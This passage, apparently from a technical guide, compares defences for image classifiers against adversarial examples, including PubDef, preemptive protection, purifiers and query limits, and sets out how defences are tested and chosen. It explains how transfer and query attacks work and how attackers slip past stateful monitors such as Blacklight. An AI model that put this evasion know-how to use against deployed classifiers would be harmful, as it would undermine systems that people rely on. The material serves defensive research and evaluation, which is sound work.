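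Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, found that one component, the balanced softmax loss, did about as well as the whole of RoBal with much less computation. During training it calculates probabilities as

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_k n_k\,e^{z_k}}$$

where $z_y$ is the network's score for class $y$ and $n_y$ is the number of training images in that class. Suppose there are 900 healthy scans and 100 lesions, and the network gives both classes the same score for a scan with a lesion. An ordinary softmax would give each class 50%, but the balanced version gives "lesion" only 10%. To get back to 50%, the network has to raise its score for "lesion" by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. The engineer leaves out the class sizes at prediction time, so the rare class keeps that advantage.

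Yue and colleagues also found that robust overfitting occurs on long-tailed data, and that data augmentation (random changes to the training images) reduces it and improves robustness. Combining augmentation with the balanced loss gave robust accuracy under AutoAttack 6.66 points higher than RoBal's on CIFAR-10-LT, a deliberately imbalanced version of CIFAR-10. This overall figure doesn't show how much the rarest classes gained.

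*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that adversarial training can leave rare classes even less robust than ordinary training does. This may be because training a network to resist every small change to thousands of common images extends the common classes into regions that belong to the rare ones. The study improves robustness on the rare classes through self-distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of another version of itself.

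All of these methods change adversarial training. It is much less clear how purifiers treat rare classes under attack, though a generative model trained mostly on common images may redraw a rare one to look like them. A team that has imbalanced data and can retrain its network should therefore start with a balanced loss and augmentation, and choose between candidates by how well they perform on the classes where mistakes are most serious.

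### Comparing a traffic sign with older photographs

Specialised tasks sometimes come with information that CIFAR-10 lacks. For example, a car can use its location to look up earlier photographs of the traffic sign in front of it. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (Etim, 2024) classifies the current view and three stored images from Google Street View, then takes a majority vote.

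The test used five American signs and one kind of attack, which searches for a shadow that makes the classifier misread the sign. Without a defence, the classifier misread all five shadowed signs, with 78% to 94% confidence. The classifier read all 15 stored images correctly, so the vote was right for all five signs. A network adversarially trained on shadowed signs read two of the five correctly.

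Five signs are too few to support the claim of 100% effectiveness. A defence that worked only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right. The result is also less informative because three of the four votes come from stored images. When those agree, the current view cannot affect the answer, so the experiment in effect tested whether the classifier can recognise clean photographs of signs.

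This becomes dangerous when a sign has really changed. If a town lowers a speed limit from 50 to 30, the three old photographs will outvote the correct new reading. Etim suggests a warning whenever the current and stored readings disagree, but acknowledges that the cause may be a new sign rather than an attack. The system would also need a warning when it has no stored images, as with new signs or in countries without Street View.

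The stored images would be more useful as a check than as a majority vote. When the readings disagree, the car could follow the more cautious one, such as the lower speed limit, and report the sign for inspection. The defence also assumes that the attacker can't alter the stored images or falsify the car's location. Within those limits, it has an advantage over adversarial training because it doesn't depend on whether the attacker uses shadows, stickers or projected light.

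### Protecting an image when it is created

Sometimes the defender controls the image before the attacker does. For example, a photographer can process a picture before publishing it, and a hospital can process a scan as it leaves the scanner. Preemptive protection makes a small change to the image at this stage to move it away from the wrong classes.

In the toy cat-and-dog classifier, for example, the cat photograph scored +0.60, and an attack at 8/255 lowered the score by 0.96, which changed the label to "dog". If the owner first changes every pixel by 8/255 in the direction opposite to the attack, the score rises to 1.56. The same attack then lowers it to 0.60, so the label is still "cat".

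In practice, the owner of an image usually doesn't know which classifier will process it. Wang and colleagues therefore use two substitutes, an accurate ordinary classifier to guess the label and an adversarially trained network to supply the gradients. Their method first changes the image to make the guessed label more certain, then computes an attack and applies the opposite change. To avoid fitting the change too closely to one network, it averages each gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. This takes 0.02 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26 seconds for an ImageNet image.

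Protecting CIFAR-10 images raised the robust accuracy of the top-ranked RobustBench network from 74.0% to 86.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and its clean accuracy from 93.9% to 95.9%. Clean accuracy probably rose because the protected image carries a hint from the ordinary classifier, which is more accurate than the robust network. If that classifier guesses wrong, the hint points to the wrong label.

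An attacker who has the second substitute network can remove most of the protection. Applying the same method to the protected image again produces nearly the same change, which the attacker can subtract. After this reversal, robust accuracy was 76.2%, close to its original level. Wang and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic because owners can keep their choice of network secret. That may be true for one photographer, but it is less likely for an app that gives millions of people the same network.

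They also provide one of the few comparisons across defence families. Robust accuracy, averaged over ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, was 61.0% with no added defence, 71.7% with DiffPure and 78.3% with preemptive protection. But the main attacks did not account for the added defences, and CIFAR-10 is neither small nor specialised.

Preemptive protection still needs a robust classifier, since it does not work on networks without adversarial training. It also protects only images that someone has already processed, so an attacker can avoid it by taking a new photograph or putting a sticker on a real stop sign. Its changes to an image can become visible on smooth backgrounds, especially after sharpening, which would be a concern for scans that a doctor also reads.

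A hospital that controls both the scanner and the classifier can use a digital signature instead, which is simpler and reveals any later change to the file without altering the pixels. Signatures fail when a legitimate service compresses or resizes the image, as social media platforms do. In tests by Wang and colleagues, JPEG compression didn't cancel the preemptive changes, so these changes suit published photographs better than files that stay within one institution.

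## What the attacker knows and can change

Many defences depend on what the attacker can access, so two teams with identical images may need different defences. Preemptive protection works only while the attacker doesn't know which network computed it. PubDef is the clearest example of this dependence. It beats adversarial training against one kind of attacker but fails completely against another.

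### Attacks built on public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, start from the transfer attack that is easiest to mount, in which the substitute network is a public classifier that anyone can download. Their threat model gives the attacker every public model trained for the same task, with these limits:

- The attacker doesn't know the target's weights or training images.
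- The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a network.
- The attacker can submit a few altered images, but not the long series of queries that some attacks need.

They leave the other attacks to ordinary security measures, such as keeping the weights secret and limiting queries. The assumption that queries are limited suits a login system that locks an account after a failed attempt better than a photo service that anyone can use all day.

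*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) sorts transfer attacks by whether the attacker's network shares the target's training data and architecture, and notes that real attackers rarely have the same data distribution as the defender. The attackers in the PubDef experiments do have the same distribution, because the public models were trained on the same CIFAR or ImageNet images as the target. A hospital with private scans would probably face weaker transfer attacks. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) similarly argues that the usual tests of transfer attacks rely on an assumption that a true black-box attacker could not make.

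### Choosing a defence as a game

Sitawarin and colleagues treat the contest between attacker and defender as a game, since the attacker picks from a finite list of public models and attack algorithms. Each row of the payoff matrix is a network the defender could use, each column is an attack, and each cell gives the network's accuracy under that attack.

Suppose there are two attacks, and the defender trains one network against each. Each network has 95% accuracy against its own attack and 50% against the other. If the defender always uses the same network, the attacker chooses the attack it wasn't trained against, and accuracy is 50%. If the defender picks a network at random for each image, accuracy is 72.5% whichever attack the attacker chooses. In an experiment with four public models and four defended networks, the best random mixture had 73.0% accuracy.

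Training one network against all four attacks worked much better, with accuracies between 90.4% and 96.3%. PubDef therefore trains a single network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y\big)\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the image altered by attack $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that attack. This resembles adversarial training, but the altered images come from fixed public models and don't change as the network learns. The engineer can generate them once, before training. For a run of 50 passes through the training set, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that PubDef needs about half the computation of adversarial training, and later runs can reuse the altered images.

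The defender can train against a few public models instead of all of them. PubDef groups the models by whether they were trained normally, against L-infinity attacks, against L2 attacks or against common corruptions, and uses one from each group. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it uses only three models, because public L2 models are hard to find. Using all 24 models on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by only about a percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

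The choice of models strongly affects robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the corruption-trained model reduced it from 88.6% to 56.9%. Models drawn at random, without making sure every group was represented, averaged 62.9%, less than adversarial training achieves.

### PubDef's results

The main test combined 24 public models with 11 attack algorithms, making 264 attacks. The attacked accuracy in the table is the accuracy under the most damaging of these. The adversarially trained networks are the most robust ones with PubDef's architectures that RobustBench listed at the time.

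| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

(The abstract gives 62% for ImageNet under attack. That matches another version of PubDef, with a simpler way of weighting the attacks, which had 62.3%.)

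PubDef was trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. Against the others, it lost 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transfer attacks occupy a small part of the space of allowed perturbations, so that a few examples cover most of it. However, the other attacks were not entirely unseen on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, because the team replaced one of its training models after checking which public models produced the most damaging attacks.

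The ImageNet comparison may also be unfair to adversarial training. The baseline is a ResNet-50 that Salman and co-authors published in 2020, and their adversarially trained ResNet-50 is also among the 24 source models. If the attacker could use the baseline itself to generate attacks against it, 36.2% is in effect a white-box result.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggests how much this could matter. Attacks built on three other robust networks fooled a ResNet-50 from the same 2020 paper on about 7% of images, compared with 32% for attacks built on that ResNet-50 itself. Losing 7% of its correct answers would take a network from 63.0% accuracy to about 59%, not far below PubDef. This estimate is rough because the tests used a single attack and only images that every network classified correctly. The baseline in the CIFAR-100 comparison is also one of the source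 models. PubDef's 20-point lead on CIFAR-10 is more reliable because the baseline there isn't among them.

When the attacker has the weights, PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, while the original adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44%. PubDef is the more accurate of the two when the attacker lacks the weights, with the same images and perturbation size.

### Newer transfer attacks

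Sitawarin and colleagues also attacked PubDef with groups of four public models at once. These attacks did less damage than the best attack from a single model, and PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.7%. The researchers left more sophisticated combinations to later work.

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has 20 downloaded networks and uses a different random four at each step of the attack, which takes no more computation than using the same four throughout. With a simple momentum attack, average success against eight ImageNet targets rose from 72.6% to 88.4%. The targets included four older defences, on which success was between 76.4% and 96.5%. But the perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the RobustBench budget for ImageNet.

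Transfer is much harder at a perturbation limit of 4/255. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 transfer and query attacks against defended ImageNet networks, and most failed even against simple adversarial training. One strong transfer attack succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended network but only 2.17% against an adversarially trained one from 2020. Building attacks on robust public models raised success by 6.49 percentage points on average, so publishing a robust network also helps attackers.

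Attackers don't need a public model trained for the target's task. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used only CLIP and unrelated public images to compute one perturbation that works on many photographs. At a large budget of 32/255, it made undefended CIFAR-10 networks give the attacker's chosen label for about 97% of images. The success rate fell to between 15% and 30% against 13 robust networks from RobustBench, and to 49% against DiffPure. A version at 16/255 also fooled commercial image-search services and chatbots.

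Neither paper lists PubDef among its targets, so PubDef's resistance to these attacks is unknown. PubDef's own tests included CLIP as a source model, but the attacks in those tests altered each image separately.

A team that cannot retrain its classifier could consider *MAPE* (2026), which places a separately trained network in front of the classifier to remove perturbations from transfer attacks. In its tests, the same network protected classifiers that were not used in its training. Like other purifiers, it faces a harder test when the attacker has a copy of the defence.

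### Query attacks and how to limit them

A query attacker needs neither the weights nor a similar model. If the service returns its confidence in each label, the attacker can make a small random change, submit the image, and keep the change if the confidence in the correct label falls. Square Attack works this way, changing square regions of the image. If the service returns only the label, the attacker can start from an image that the service already misclassifies and move it step by step towards the original image, keeping the wrong label throughout.

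A **rate limit** has to be very strict to stop an attacker who can see confidences. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the undefended network in the PubDef tests from 96.3% to 36.6% with only 100 queries per image. An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts.

**Returning only the label** helps the defender more when images are large. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the average perturbation that a label-only attack needed after 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network had an average of about 7/255, which is within the usual budget, compared with 12/255 for PubDef and 39/255 for the adversarially trained network. On ImageNet, the average was at least 30/255 for all three. When the attacker could see confidences, 1,000 queries reduced the undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to 17.9%.

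Transfer attacks can make label-only attacks faster. Xu and colleagues report that one such attack needed 10,522 queries on average against an ImageNet network, but 2,350 when it started from their CLIP perturbation. At 100 queries a day per account, that shortens the attack from three and a half months to less than four weeks. With ten accounts, the shorter attack would take two or three days.

Random noise makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a small change to an image helped. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy when the service adds noise to each incoming image. A noise level of 0.02 is about five steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

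| Network | Noise level | Clean | Square Attack, 100 queries | Square Attack, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Undefended | 0.01 | 92.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
| Undefended | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 0 | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.01 | 85.2% | 80.7% | 76.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
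| PubDef | 0 | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | 0.01 | 92.6% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

Without noise, PubDef is far less robust to 1,000 queries than the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for a network with no defence. Sitawarin and colleagues call PubDef the most robust of the three when noise is added, but its lead is at most one point, and at a noise level of 0.01 it is slightly behind after 1,000 queries. The noise also reduces its advantage on clean images from 10.8 points to 3.9.

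These figures come from the standard Square Attack. An attacker who expects the noise can submit each image several times and average the confidences. Averaging 16 submissions reduces the random variation to a quarter but requires 16 times as many queries, so noise works best with a limit on queries.

**Monitoring** looks for the long series of nearly identical images that query attacks submit. Blacklight, a system published in 2022, stores a compact fingerprint of each submitted image and rejects new images that match earlier ones too closely. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) showed that attackers can use some early queries to learn what the monitor counts as similar, then keep later images just different enough to avoid rejection. This raised the success rate of query attacks against Blacklight and similar monitors from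 near zero to almost 100% on several datasets. Monitoring also cannot stop a transfer attack that works on the first submission.

### Changes outside the trained budget

An attacker can also exceed the defender's perturbation budget. A sticker of 22 × 22 pixels covers about 1% of a 224 × 224 photograph. If it changes each covered value by half the brightness range, the change has an L2 length of about 19, three times that of changing every value in the image by 4/255. Warmer lighting that raises all the red values by 20/255 also exceeds the usual L-infinity budgets, though most people would see nothing suspicious. Adversarial training within a small L-infinity budget covers neither change.

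A physical attacker's sticker has to work from several distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker optimises its average effect over many simulated views, much as EOT averages over a purifier's random draws. But the attacker needs no access to the image file, and digital signatures don't help because the object is altered before the camera records it.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that training on every kind of change at once cannot always make a classifier robust to all of them. In the paper's model, each image has one strong pixel, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and many very noisy weak pixels, which average $+\eta$ for cats and $-\eta$ for dogs. One attacker may change every pixel by $2\eta$, which gives a cat the weak pixels of a dog but barely affects the strong one. The other has an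 L1 budget of 2, which limits the total size of the changes and is enough to flip the strong pixel but far too little to shift thousands of weak ones.

A cat after the first attack has a cat's strong pixel and a dog's weak pixels, and so does a dog after the second attack. No classifier can tell the two apart, so one that labels more of these cats correctly must mislabel more of these dogs. The same holds with cats and dogs swapped. No classifier can therefore average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, although one that looks only at the strong pixel can do well against the first, and one that looks only at the weak pixels can do well against the second.

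Photographs may not behave like this model, but Tramèr and Boneh found similar conflicts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their networks trained on several attacks at once were all less robust than networks trained on each attack separately. On MNIST, training against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together gave only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking.

Defences against some kinds of change conflict less than others. Sitawarin and colleagues found that perturbations built on L-infinity-trained and L2-trained networks were more alike than those from most other pairs of groups. This fits an earlier finding by Croce and Hein that robustness partly carries over between norms. A team that expects both L-infinity and L2 attacks therefore has some hope of training a network to resist both, but it would need to test separately for stickers and colour changes.

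*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of 18 attacks outside the usual norms, including simulated snow and elastic distortion. It is meant for testing networks that were not trained on these attacks. Kaufmann et al. found that existing measures of robustness did not capture how well networks resisted them. A high position on RobustBench is therefore weak evidence that a network will resist unexpected changes. The low-frequency attack that defeated both DiffPure and an adversarially trained network also supports this conclusion.

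Attacks that are not limited by a norm bound can also transfer between models. *StyleAT* (2026) studies semantic attacks on face recognition, which change the style of an image instead of adding small pixel noise. It compares two such attacks across seven recognition models and finds that one transfers better, a difference that varying the number of attack steps did not explain. A defender therefore cannot assume that every style attack will weaken on an unfamiliar network, or that testing against one covers the others.

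### Whether a secret defence stays isolated

Some teams publish how their defence works but keep the exact version secret, or switch between several. In *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021) proposed choosing from a collection of defences at test time. Each defence failed on its own against an attacker who knew it, but an attack tailored to one was much weaker against another.

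*Shared Vulnerabilities*, published in July 2026, tested whether such differences really protect purifiers. The attacker knew the ResNet-50 classifier but not the purifier in front of it. An ordinary PGD attack on the classifier alone succeeded on 16% of images on average over eight purifiers. The attacker then placed a simple diffusion purifier, with only three denoising steps, in front of the classifier and attacked the two together. The resulting images fooled the system with the other purifiers 58% to 96% of the time at a budget of 4/255. (The study's headline average of 80.4% includes an undefended classifier. Without it, the average is 79.5%.)

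The attack's success rate against DiffPure was 63.6% with the diffusion stand-in, but 7.4% with a purifier that only averages neighbouring pixels. This difference may reconcile the two papers. Switching defences can stop an attacker who prepares for a weak one, but it protects much less if an attack on a strong one also works on the other defences.

Every test shared the same classifier, so these results don't show that a purifier is useless when the classifier is also secret. The study also didn't test attacks that transfer between families, such as from an adversarially trained network to a purifier.

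Attacks transferred much less often between adversarially trained networks. Across four of them, transferred attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, while direct attacks succeeded 30% of the time. The study's warning that breaking one defence exposes its whole family therefore applies mainly to purifiers. The study argues that future attacks may expose adversarially trained networks in the same way, but this is still a prediction.

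### Whether white-box tests are too pessimistic

Sitawarin and colleagues consider the white-box attacker unrealistic because strong attacks take expertise and companies can hide their weights. They cite the 2023 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They also object that defending against the worst case lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers it by 11 points and PubDef barely lowers it at all. If attackers can reach a service only through a few queries, the white-box test would lead a team to reject PubDef for a weakness that those attackers may be unable to exploit.

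But secrecy can fail, and Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can extract the weights of any model that ships to users, citing work on Google's phishing filter and Tesla's Autopilot. They also concede that a well-funded attacker could collect images, label them with the target model's predictions and train a private substitute. PubDef would not have been trained on attacks from that substitute.

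Attackers also need less and less expertise. *AutoAdvExBench* showed that AI agents can already break some published defences on their own. Automation doesn't give an attacker the weights, but it can make training a substitute model much easier, and PubDef assumes that the attacker cannot train one. PubDef's threat model is therefore likely to become less realistic, even for a company that keeps its weights secret.

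In tests by Djilani and colleagues, networks trained to resist strong white-box attacks also resisted transfer and query attacks. White-box accuracy can therefore help in choosing between adversarially trained networks, even if it exaggerates the danger to each of them. It is no help in choosing between different families of defence, because PubDef and an undefended network both have 0% white-box accuracy.

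A team that runs its classifier on its own servers can reasonably give weight to transfer and query tests if it limits queries and has a plan for leaked weights. For a classifier inside a phone app or a car, the white-box figure is the relevant one because every customer has a copy of the weights.

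## Comparing candidates and making the choice

Published scores can narrow down the candidates, but they come from other people's images and often assume a different attacker. A team can make its own comparison in six steps:

1. State who might alter the images, what those people can access and what they can change. Estimate how costly an error on an attacked image is compared with an ordinary error.
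2. Measure the data, including the number of images in each class, the share of wrong labels, the distance between classes, and whether robust accuracy is still rising as the training set grows.
3. Rule out every defence that needs access, time or images that the project doesn't have.
4. Test one remaining candidate from each family, alongside an undefended network.
5. Among the candidates that withstand the attacker the team has to plan for, choose the one with the lowest expected cost.
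6. Write down what would reopen the choice, such as leaked weights, a new attack on the defence, a new camera or a change in how often attacks occur.

### Random changes or deliberate ones

A team that mainly worries about non-malicious image changes, such as sensor noise or compression, may not need a defence against attackers. *PRBENCH* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured robustness to both random changes and attacks for 229 networks on seven image sets. For random changes, it estimates how often a network still labels an image correctly after noise of a given size is added.

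By this measure, adversarial training beat training on noisy images at every noise level for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods against random changes. But their score counts only images that the network labels correctly without noise, so a network pays no penalty for its mistakes on clean images. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network labels correctly both with and without noise:

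| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| On Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

Noise hardly affects the adversarially trained network, but its clean accuracy is so much lower that it matches the network trained on Gaussian noise only when the noise reaches 0.12, about 31 brightness steps. Under AutoAttack, however, the adversarially trained network had 46.3% accuracy, while the ordinary network and the one trained on uniform noise both had 0%. Training on uniform noise took 3 seconds per pass through the images, the same as ordinary training, while adversarial training took 30. If the camera is noisy and nobody has a reason to attack, training on noise is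 the better choice.

### How common attacks have to be

Adversarial training and most other defences cost some clean accuracy, so they pay off only if attacks are common or harmful enough. Let $p$ be the share of incoming images that an attacker has altered, and $k$ the cost of an error on one of them relative to an ordinary error. Suppose the defence lowers clean accuracy by $C$ and raises accuracy on attacked images by $G$. The extra errors on clean images and the errors prevented on attacked ones balance when

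$$(1-p)\,C = k\,p\,G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{C}{C+kG}$$

In the ImageNet transfer-attack tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, the adversarially trained network was 17.4 points less accurate than the undefended one on clean images ($C$) and 36.2 points more accurate under attack ($G$). With $k = 1$, it breaks even when 17.4 / (17.4 + 36.2), or about 32%, of all images are attacks. If an error on an attacked image is 100 times as bad as one on a clean image ($k = 100$), the break-even rate falls to about 0.5%.

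| Defence and image set | Clean accuracy lost | Attacked accuracy gained | Break-even, $k = 1$ | Break-even, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 11.0 points | 68.8 points | 14% | 0.16% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 12.7 points | 32.8 points | 28% | 0.39% |
| Adversarial training, ImageNet | 17.4 points | 36.2 points | 32% | 0.48% |
| PubDef, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 points | 88.6 points | 0.2% | 0.002% |
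| PubDef, CIFAR-100 | 5.3 points | 50.8 points | 9.4% | 0.10% |
| PubDef, ImageNet | 1.8 points | 63.0 points | 2.8% | 0.03% |

PubDef's rates apply only to transfer attacks from public models, the threat it was designed for. The rates for adversarial training also depend on the network. On average, the 30 ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* lose 8.5 points of clean accuracy and have a robust accuracy of 46.7% under AutoAttack. If an undefended network fails on every attacked image, the break-even rate for these averages would be about 15% at $k = 1$.

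The formula assumes that all errors on attacked images are equally harmful, that the test attack resembles the real ones, and that $p$ doesn't depend on which network the team deploys. Real attacks are often cruder than those in the tests. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector whose image classifier marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

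Suppose the undefended ImageNet network still labels half of such crudely altered images correctly. Adversarial training could then gain at most 13 points, because its accuracy under attack cannot exceed its clean accuracy of 63.0%. The break-even rate at $k = 1$ would be at least 57%. The phishing case also shows how hard it is to estimate $p$. About 2% of the uncertain samples were attacks, but this is a poor guide to the rate among all samples, because the uncertain samples would not include attacks that fooled the classifier into a confident answer.

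Attackers may also change $p$ in response to the defence. With the ImageNet figures, $k = 10$ and 5% of images attacked, the errors on 100 images do as much harm as 69 ordinary errors without a defence and 67 with adversarial training. If the defence discourages attackers and the share of attacked images falls to 1%, the figure for adversarial training falls to 43. If attackers send more images because fewer succeed, and the share rises to 10%, it rises to 97. A team should therefore calculate the harm for a range of attack rates, and let the rate differ between the defended and undefended systems.

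### Drawing up the shortlist

Practical constraints can rule out whole families of defences before any testing. A team that cannot retrain its classifier can drop adversarial training and PubDef. If the system has to answer within a tenth of a second, it usually has no time to run a diffusion purifier or classify thousands of noisy copies of each image. PubDef is also unsuitable for software that gives every user a copy of the weights.

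In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, NIST says three classes of defence have proved resilient against altered inputs: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no allowed change alters the label. Besides the usual loss of clean accuracy and extra computation, NIST notes that formal verification scales poorly to large networks and handles only certain operations. Adversarial training and smoothing are therefore more practical for a large image classifier.

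NIST's list doesn't include purification by itself, although it does include smoothing with a diffusion denoiser. NIST also warns that most defences are empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may still break them. It still sees value in testing before deployment, because blocking known attacks can make a successful attack require more effort or skill than many attackers can manage.

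### Testing the candidates fairly

All candidates should face the same images, the same perturbation budget and an attacker with the same knowledge, but each defence needs an attack designed to defeat it. HEART's *How to Create Defenses*, a tutorial for a robustness-testing library, shows why. An undefended network labelled 33% of attacked aerial images correctly, and adversarial training raised this to 58% on the same attacked images. But when the tutorial's code generated a new attack against the retrained network, accuracy fell back to 33%. The tutorial used only 12 images, which also served as the training set, so its results are an illustration and not evidence against adversarial training.

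Croce and colleagues give a more serious example, a defence that corrects a network's internal activations for each image. Its developers had argued that adaptive attacks on it were infeasible. In a replication at a budget of 2/255, the defence had 34.5% robust accuracy when the attack targeted only the underlying classifier. An attack that approximated the defence's gradient reduced this to 9.5%, and a stronger optimiser to 5.6%.

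For defences that optimise at test time, Croce and colleagues recommend several kinds of attack:

- Transfer attacks from the underlying classifier and from other public networks, keeping the altered images even when they didn't fool the source network.
- Attacks that use only the system's outputs, such as Square Attack, which needs confidences, and RayS, which needs only labels.
- Gradient attacks on the whole system, with BPDA or EOT where the defence blocks or randomises gradients.
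- An attack designed for the particular defence, which should do more damage than the standard ones.

An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack tested. In one test, accuracy was 65.9% under transfer attacks and 61.1% under an attack on the defence itself. Accuracy was 61.0% when an image counted as broken if either attack succeeded.

Testing at rising budgets helps to reveal gradient masking. Robust accuracy should never increase with the budget, and at an L-infinity budget of 0.5 it should be no better than guessing, because the attacker can turn every pixel of every image mid-grey. If accuracy is still high at that budget, the attack has failed. Trying another loss function also helps. A network that Zhang and colleagues trained on the most harmful samples of random noise had 33.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but 0% under an attack with a different loss.

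The choice of baseline also matters. Comparing a defended network with an undefended one of the same architecture measures the accuracy lost to the defence itself, while comparing it with the best ordinary network the team could deploy measures the accuracy the project would give up. In *VanillaBench*, the average loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet roughly doubles, to 17.9 points, under the second comparison. A weak robust baseline can also make a purifier look good. On SVHN's house numbers, Croce and colleagues found that one purifier raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but standard adversarial training alone can reach more than 40%.

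Robust accuracy for each class shows whether the average hides failures on rare classes or classes where errors are serious. With detectors, the team also has to decide how to count refused images. HEART's tutorial leaves detected attacks out of the evaluation, so a detector that catches every attack gets 100% robust accuracy, but so would a program that refused every image. The comparison therefore needs a separate penalty for refusing clean images.

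Finally, the test should use the version of the network that will be deployed. Phones and cameras often store weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation, and NIST warns that this can make a network less robust.

### How many images a test needs

Adaptive attacks take so much computation that researchers often run them on a few hundred images or fewer. If a candidate labels a share $a$ of $n$ test images correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

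$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 12 points either way for 64 images, 4.3 points for 512 and 1 point for 10,000. For HEART's 12 images it would be about 28 points. Repeating a test on the same 64 images with other random seeds averages out the randomness of the defence, but it doesn't make those images more representative.

Using the same images for every candidate makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two defences are tested on the same 512 images, and the first alone is right on 40 of them while the second alone is right on 20. The first is 3.9 points ahead, with a margin of about 3 points, so the lead is probably real. If each defence had its own set of 512 images, the margin would be about 6 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

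Picking the highest score also favours lucky candidates. If five equally robust defences were each tested on a different set of 512 images, the best score would on average be about 2.6 points too high. A team can correct for this by tuning and choosing on one set of images, then retesting the winner on a second set. None of these margins account for a weak attack, which can exaggerate robust accuracy by tens of points however many images the test uses.

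### Expected cost or worst case

NIST deliberately leaves open how an organisation should choose, and says that in most cases there is no mathematically best trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It recommends plotting the candidates' accuracy against their robustness and rejecting any candidate that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front.

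On CIFAR-100, for example, Sitawarin and colleagues also tested TRS, a defence against transfer attacks that combines several networks. With adversarial training, TRS had 63.9% clean accuracy and 39.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 68.8% and 32.8% for a single adversarially trained network. Neither is better on both measures. PubDef beats both of them on both measures, with 76.2% and 50.8%, so it is the best choice of the three, but only against this kind of attacker.

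To choose between TRS and the single network, a team must decide how much each measure matters. Zhang and colleagues combine accuracy, robustness, training time and other measures into one score with equal weights, while *VanillaBench* keeps clean and robust accuracy separate because any single score hides information. Equal weights are hard to justify for a particular application, but the attack rate and error costs give weights with a clear meaning. The break-even formula also works for two defences, with $C$ and $G$ as the differences between them. TRS is better than the single network if more than 44% of images are attacks when $k = 1$, or more than 0.8% when $k = 100$.

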